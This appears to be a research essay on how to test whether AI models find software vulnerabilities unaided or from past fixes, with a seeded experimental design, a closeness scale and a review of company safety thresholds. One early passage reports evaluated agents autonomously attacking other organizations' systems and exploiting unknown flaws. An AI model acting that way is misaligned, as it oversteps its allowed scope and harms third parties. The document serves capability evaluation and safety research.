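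The scale doesn't show whether a model can discover vulnerabilities unaided either, because it measures how much of the work people do, not how much information the system receives. AFuzz orders its seeds automatically and can go from an old bug to a tested new one without human help. Such a system could reach A4 while depending on a known bug for every find. In Heelan's experiment, o3 had no seed, but it was less autonomous than AFuzz because a person had selected all the code.

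### From whether to how much

For the strongest models, direct evidence of unaided discovery has largely replaced inference from their ability to find variants. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to. Lbath and colleagues rate the model A4, with expert accuracy even on code that people had audited and fuzzed for years.

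They also describe a case at A5. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating began attacking other organizations' systems without human direction. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in those systems. Hugging Face, one of the victims, and the independent evaluator METR confirmed this. Nobody had asked the agents to attack or told them about a known bug in those systems.

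Current models can discover vulnerabilities without being given a known one to start from. In a February description quoted by Schneier, Anthropic listed three ways Opus 4.6 finds bugs: looking for bugs similar to ones already fixed, spotting patterns that often cause problems, and understanding the logic of the code. Its finds in Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF are examples of these, respectively. The share of finds that comes from each method is unknown, so it is unclear how often models rely on past fixes that they look up themselves.

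Even a search of a whole program can include variant analysis. The Mythos scan of cURL covered 178,000 lines of code, and its report, which Stenberg quotes, mentions a "variant-hunt mapping" built from cURL's list of past vulnerabilities (the project had published 188). The report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, and cURL's security team accepted one. Stenberg's account does not link that one to a specific past flaw, so it could have come from variant analysis or from open-ended search.

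"Depends on" can also mean either that the model started from an old fix or that it would have missed the vulnerability without one. In another invented example, a model finds 100 vulnerabilities, 40 of them by starting from an old fix. Without old fixes, it might still have found 25 of those 40 by another route. Counting from its logs, 40% of its finds depend on past fixes, but only 15% would be lost without them. Park and Yun's experiment points to a much greater loss on V8, where removing the seeds cut the total from nine bugs to two at about the same cost.

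The answer affects which programs are most exposed. Park and Yun note that new projects may have few past bug reports, and that public CVE entries for closed-source software such as Windows are often too brief to serve as seeds. They had to write the seeds by hand to try AFuzz on the Windows kernel. If models depend heavily on past fixes, these programs should yield fewer bugs for the same money.

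The share may also change over time, because any new bug that developers fix publicly can become a seed for someone else. AFuzz used Big Sleep's Maglev bug as its seed for the Turboshaft bug within months.

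## How should a test measure variant finding separately from open-ended discovery?

Park and Yun's agent found more bugs in V8 when it started from past ones, but their experiment can't show why. The past bugs may have helped by revealing the developers' mistakes, by directing the agent to one part of the program, or by making its runs more varied. To separate these effects, a test has to run the same model on the same code with the same budget, and vary only the information the model starts with.

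### Five starting points

Suppose a team picks one large program and 50 security fixes from its past. It runs an agent 50 times in each of five conditions and pairs each run with one of the fixes:

| Condition | What the agent receives besides the code |
|---|---|
| No seed | A request to find vulnerabilities |
| Bug type only | The type of bug that the paired fix repaired, such as a missing check on a slot number |
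| Real past fix | The message and diff of the paired fix |
| Placebo | The message and diff of a commit that changed the same component for some other reason |
| Fix from another project | A fix for the same type of bug in a different program |

The no-seed runs measure open-ended discovery. Comparing the other conditions shows what each part of a seed contributes:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
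|---|---|
| Bug type only against no seed | Knowing what kind of flaw to look for |
| Placebo against no seed | Having a particular component to start in |
| Real past fix against placebo | Learning about the mistake itself |
| Fix from another project against bug type only | Seeing a worked example that gives no location in the target |
| Real past fix against fix from another project | Knowing that this program's developers made the mistake, and roughly where |

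Perhaps any commit that touched virtual tables would have led Big Sleep to the bug it found in SQLite. Without a placebo, testers would credit such a find to variant analysis.

The team has to match each placebo commit to its real fix by component, size and date. A random commit from elsewhere in the program would differ from the fix in location as well as content, and a newer one might lead the agent to less tested code. Both conditions also need the same prompt, such as a request to look for unfixed vulnerabilities related to "this commit". If the prompt called only the real fixes security fixes, that label might explain the difference in results. The team should also check that the placebo is not a security fix with an uninformative message.

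No run should have access to the commit history or the internet, because an agent without a seed could find one there, as Opus 4.6 did in Ghostscript. A sixth condition could allow access to the history, to measure how well a model chooses its own seeds. The team should fix the budget for each run as well as the total. In Park and Yun's experiment, the length of the runs changed along with the starting information.

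For the last condition, the team should report how similar the other project is, because a fix from a less similar program might help less. Dong and colleagues compared the introductory documents of seven programs for training AI models, using a measure on which identical texts score 1. LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift scored 0.92, above the median of 0.88 for all pairs.

### A worked example

Suppose each run gets 2 million tokens, or 100 million per condition. All the results here are invented:

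| Condition | Confirmed distinct bugs | Bugs per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No seed | 6 | 0.06 |
| Bug type only | 9 | 0.09 |
| Fix from another project | 12 | 0.12 |
| Placebo | 15 | 0.15 |
| Real past fix | 24 | 0.24 |

The rate in the last row is four times the rate in the first, but only half of that gain comes from learning about the mistake behind the known bug. An irrelevant commit provides the other half, raising the rate from 0.06 to 0.15. The fix from another project adds just 0.03 to the rate the model reaches with the name of the bug type.

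These results would also show that the model can find vulnerabilities unaided, though it would use about 17 million tokens per vulnerability instead of 4 million. If the placebo instead did as well as the real fix, the model would need only a starting point, which a list of file names could provide. If only the real fixes led to bugs, the model's success at finding variants would be poor evidence that it could find vulnerabilities without a seed.

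The most informative comparison, 24 finds against 15, needs the most data. If the two conditions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen in about one test in five, while a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would happen in about one in 700. With four times as many finds in each condition, 96 against 60, the one-in-five chance would fall to about one in 200.

### How close is the find to the seed?

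The counts treat all new bugs alike, although some will be near-copies of the seed and others will have nothing to do with it. A four-level scale can separate them:

| Level | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same root cause | One thorough repair would remove both bugs | `from_menu` and `from_file`, which both call the unprotected `save` |
| Same pattern | One description covers both mistakes, but each needs its own repair | `save` and `save_label` |
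| Same component | The mistakes differ but are in the same part of the program | A missing check in `save` and a memory leak a few lines below it |
| Unrelated | None of the above | |

"Same root cause" is narrower here than in Zheng and colleagues' definition of a variant, which would include `save_label`. Reviewers can test for this level by thoroughly repairing the seed's mistake and rerunning the new bug's proof of concept. If the proof of concept no longer works, the two bugs share a root cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar check, in which an agent repairs the files that contain a known bug to see whether a model's attack depended on that bug.

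Here is how three finds from earlier sections score:

| Find | Closeness to its seed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ghostscript, by Opus 4.6 | Same root cause | The fix added a size check for one use of a function, and another use lacked it. A check inside the function would probably protect both. |
| ms-swift, by InfraScope | Same pattern, in another program | Both programs load a file from a location the user supplies without making sure it is safe, but each needs its own fix. |
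| SQLite, by Big Sleep | Same component at most | The seed changed how the query planner numbers conditions, and the bug was in one virtual table's own code. |

The SQLite bug counts as "same component" only if the component includes everything that handles conditions on virtual tables. If a component is a single source file, the bug counts as unrelated to its seed. The team therefore has to define the components before it sees any results.

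The people who assign the levels should not know which condition a bug came from, because someone who knows that the agent had a seed is likely to see a resemblance. They should also compare every bug with the fix paired with that run, even if the agent never saw it, since some bugs will resemble the fix by chance. The invented results might break down like this:

| Closeness to the paired fix | No seed | Placebo | Real past fix |
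|---|---|---|---|
| Same root cause | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Same pattern | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Same component | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Unrelated | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent found 13 close relatives with the real fixes and 3 with the placebo, which accounts for the whole difference between those conditions. The team could then report 0.10 variants per million tokens found because of the fix and, separately, 0.06 bugs per million tokens in open-ended search. If the extra bugs had been in the "same component" row instead, the fixes would mainly have directed the agent to buggier code.

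### Tasks from past bugs and their variants

Nobody knows how many bugs a current program contains, so a test on it can count finds but not misses. To measure misses, the team can use a past bug and a variant that somebody found later:

1. Restore the program to its state just after the developers fixed the first bug.
2. Check that the variant's proof of concept works on this version and stops working once the variant's own fix is in place.
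3. Run the agent on this version in each of the five conditions.
4. Record whether it finds the variant.

Zheng and colleagues' 32 Chromium variants would be one source of pairs, but many candidates would not pass these steps. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *CyberGym-E2E* from bugs that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found. They dropped about half because the fix had an uninformative message or included unrelated changes, then dropped 15% of the rest for reasons such as being unable to reproduce the bug. That left about 43%. In a pair, the first bug only has to pass the check on its fix, but the variant has to pass both checks. If the two bugs pass or fail independently, about 21 of every 100 pairs would become usable tasks.

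*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes CyberGym's grading rule that an input must not crash the patched version, because an agent may reach the flaw by a path that the developers' patch did not cover. In a test of variant finding, this rule would count such a variant as a failure.

Lee and colleagues instead run each input on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions, and use a language model to judge which flaw caused the crash. When they checked this judge against known answers, 99.1% of the inputs it accepted were valid, and it accepted 97.2% of the valid ones. A variant test could use the same method to record whether the agent found the expected variant, another relative of the seed, or something else.

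Recording how far each failed run got would also be useful, because a seed could help an agent find the flaw, trigger it, or both. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* reports that small models, given a description of a bug, almost always identified the right function and the right theory, even when they failed to write an input that triggered the bug.

### Ways a historical test can go wrong

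The model may have memorized the variant from its training data. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the description and patch for a 2023 bug in V8, CVE-2023-6702, and asked for a working exploit. Astra failed to exploit that bug, then recalled another, CVE-2024-0517, which OpenAI reports it used to run its own code. In a test built from historical pairs of bugs, such recall could look like excellent variant analysis.

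The best protection against a model having already seen the answers is to test it on variants that became public after its training cutoff. OpenAI used recent V8 bugs in its exploitation test for a similar reason. But recent pairs of known bugs and variants are scarce, and some become unusable with each new model because its training data may include them.

Historical pairs are also a biased sample, because each one exists only if somebody found the second bug. Variants that are hard to find will be underrepresented. If fuzzers found most of the sample, variants that don't cause a crash will be underrepresented too. Every task also has a variant to find, whereas most real fixes don't lead to one. The team can add fixes with no known variant to measure how often the agent raises false alarms, but it has to investigate each report because some may describe real bugs.

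The agent may also find the answer in the files. A copy of a project's repository normally includes its later history, and deleting the newest branch can leave the commits behind. The team should export the source code as plain files and remove any later tests, release notes and bug reports. Other leftover files can matter too. In the study of small models, the agents were not supposed to have a runnable copy of the program, but the archive for one project, Wt, still contained one. Agents ran it in 27 of 36 attempts, which let them test inputs before submitting them. They could not do this in the other nine tasks.

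### How much results vary between runs

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model finds the same bug when it repeats the same search. They work with AISLE, which develops AI security tools, and built the benchmark from 95 CVEs that AISLE's system had found in eight open-source projects. Ten cheaper models searched for each bug four times in each of two setups. The models received the vulnerable files but no description of the bug and no fix. A finding counted only if it identified the same code path, root cause, attack condition and impact as the CVE.

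The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 bugs over four passes. But single passes were unreliable. In 62% of the cases where a model found a bug, it missed that bug in at least one of its four identical passes. On average, one pass found 68% of the bugs that the same model found in four. A test with one run per condition could easily rank two conditions in the wrong order.

The same figure means that four times the budget found only about one and a half times as many bugs. So the team in the worked example couldn't get four times as many finds by running the same searches four times. It would need more fixes or more programs.

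The two setups also differed in starting information. In one, a model first wrote a short briefing on what the code does and how an attacker might reach it. Out of 950 combinations of model and bug, the models succeeded in 514 with the briefing and 493 without it. The uncertainty range for the difference was from 6 fewer successes with the briefing to 47 more, so even 7,600 runs were too few to tell whether it helped. The briefing increased the number of distinct findings from 1,664 to 2,088, which is 25% more to review. A seed may have a larger effect than a briefing, but a test with a few dozen runs could still miss it.

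These results do not measure open-ended discovery, because every model received the right files to examine. Newer and stronger models may also be more consistent. The judge was another OpenAI model, and nobody has checked its decisions by hand.

### What a report should disclose

Anyone who publishes a vulnerability that an AI system found should report enough for readers to tell which of the five conditions the search most resembled, and how many attempts it took:

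- All the seeds they tried, including those that led to nothing.
- The number of runs for each seed, and how many of them found the bug.
- The total budget in tokens and money, including failed runs and human review.
- Who chose the seeds, and how. A person who already suspects a bug may choose a fix that leads to it, whereas a random draw avoids this.
- What else the agent could read, such as the commit history, the bug tracker, the internet or notes from earlier runs.
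- The exact version and build of the program, and the tools the agent had.
- How they merged duplicates.

The build tested can make a large difference to the result. OpenAI reports that Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that the build lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the public release.

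The rule for merging duplicates can also change the totals. Simecek and colleagues merged findings that gave a reviewer the same issue to act on, using fixed rules for clear matches and a language model for doubtful ones. Two unprotected calls to `save` are one bug if the rule counts repairs and two if it counts faulty lines. The team should choose its rule before the test and merge duplicates only within each condition. If it merged them across conditions, a bug that the agent found both with and without a seed would count for only one condition.

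### Would a variant count toward a company's danger threshold?

AI companies publish thresholds for the capabilities they think call for stronger safeguards. The leading companies treat variants quite differently from one another in their thresholds for cyber attacks.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach the "High" level by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A variant could count toward this level whether or not the model started from a known vulnerability, provided the model could also exploit the variant.

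A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention". An unpatched variant is a zero-day, so it would count if the model found the old fix by itself. If a person chose the fix as a seed, the choice could count as intervention. OpenAI also summarizes the threshold as working "without a person guiding each step", which would more clearly allow a person to supply a seed at the start. The other route to Critical, a new kind of attack from "only a high level desired goal", seems to rule out a seed.

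Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold does not mention vulnerability discovery, so a variant would count to the extent that it helped an attacker, however the model found it. This is a sensible way to measure danger, because attackers can read public fixes too. A company that tested its models only without seeds could underestimate what an attacker could do with those models. But the threshold doesn't show whether a model can discover vulnerabilities unaided, and the framework doesn't specify what information a model should have during the tests.

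The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has no separate cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. Anthropic does test its models' cyber abilities, but finding a variant can't count toward a cyber threshold because there isn't one. Anthropic's account of the Mythos Preview searches doesn't make clear what access the model had to commit histories.

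OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is more specific about several tests:

| Test | What Astra had at the start |
|---|---|
| ExploitBench | The source code, the history up to the fix, a description of the bug, the diff, and builds from before and after the fix |
| ExploitGym | A description of the bug and an input that triggers it |
| Sandbox Bench | The source code of the target and its dependencies, and an isolated copy to attack |
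| Browser and operating system tests | A goal, the source code, builds, standard tools and web access |

The browser and operating system tests come closest to the no-seed condition. The experts who supervised them could not suggest ideas or steer the research, and Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in each target. But Astra had web access, so it could have looked up past fixes, and OpenAI does not report whether it did. OpenAI also does not explain in the card how the two zero-days Astra found while exploiting recent V8 bugs were related to those bugs, so readers cannot place them on the closeness scale.
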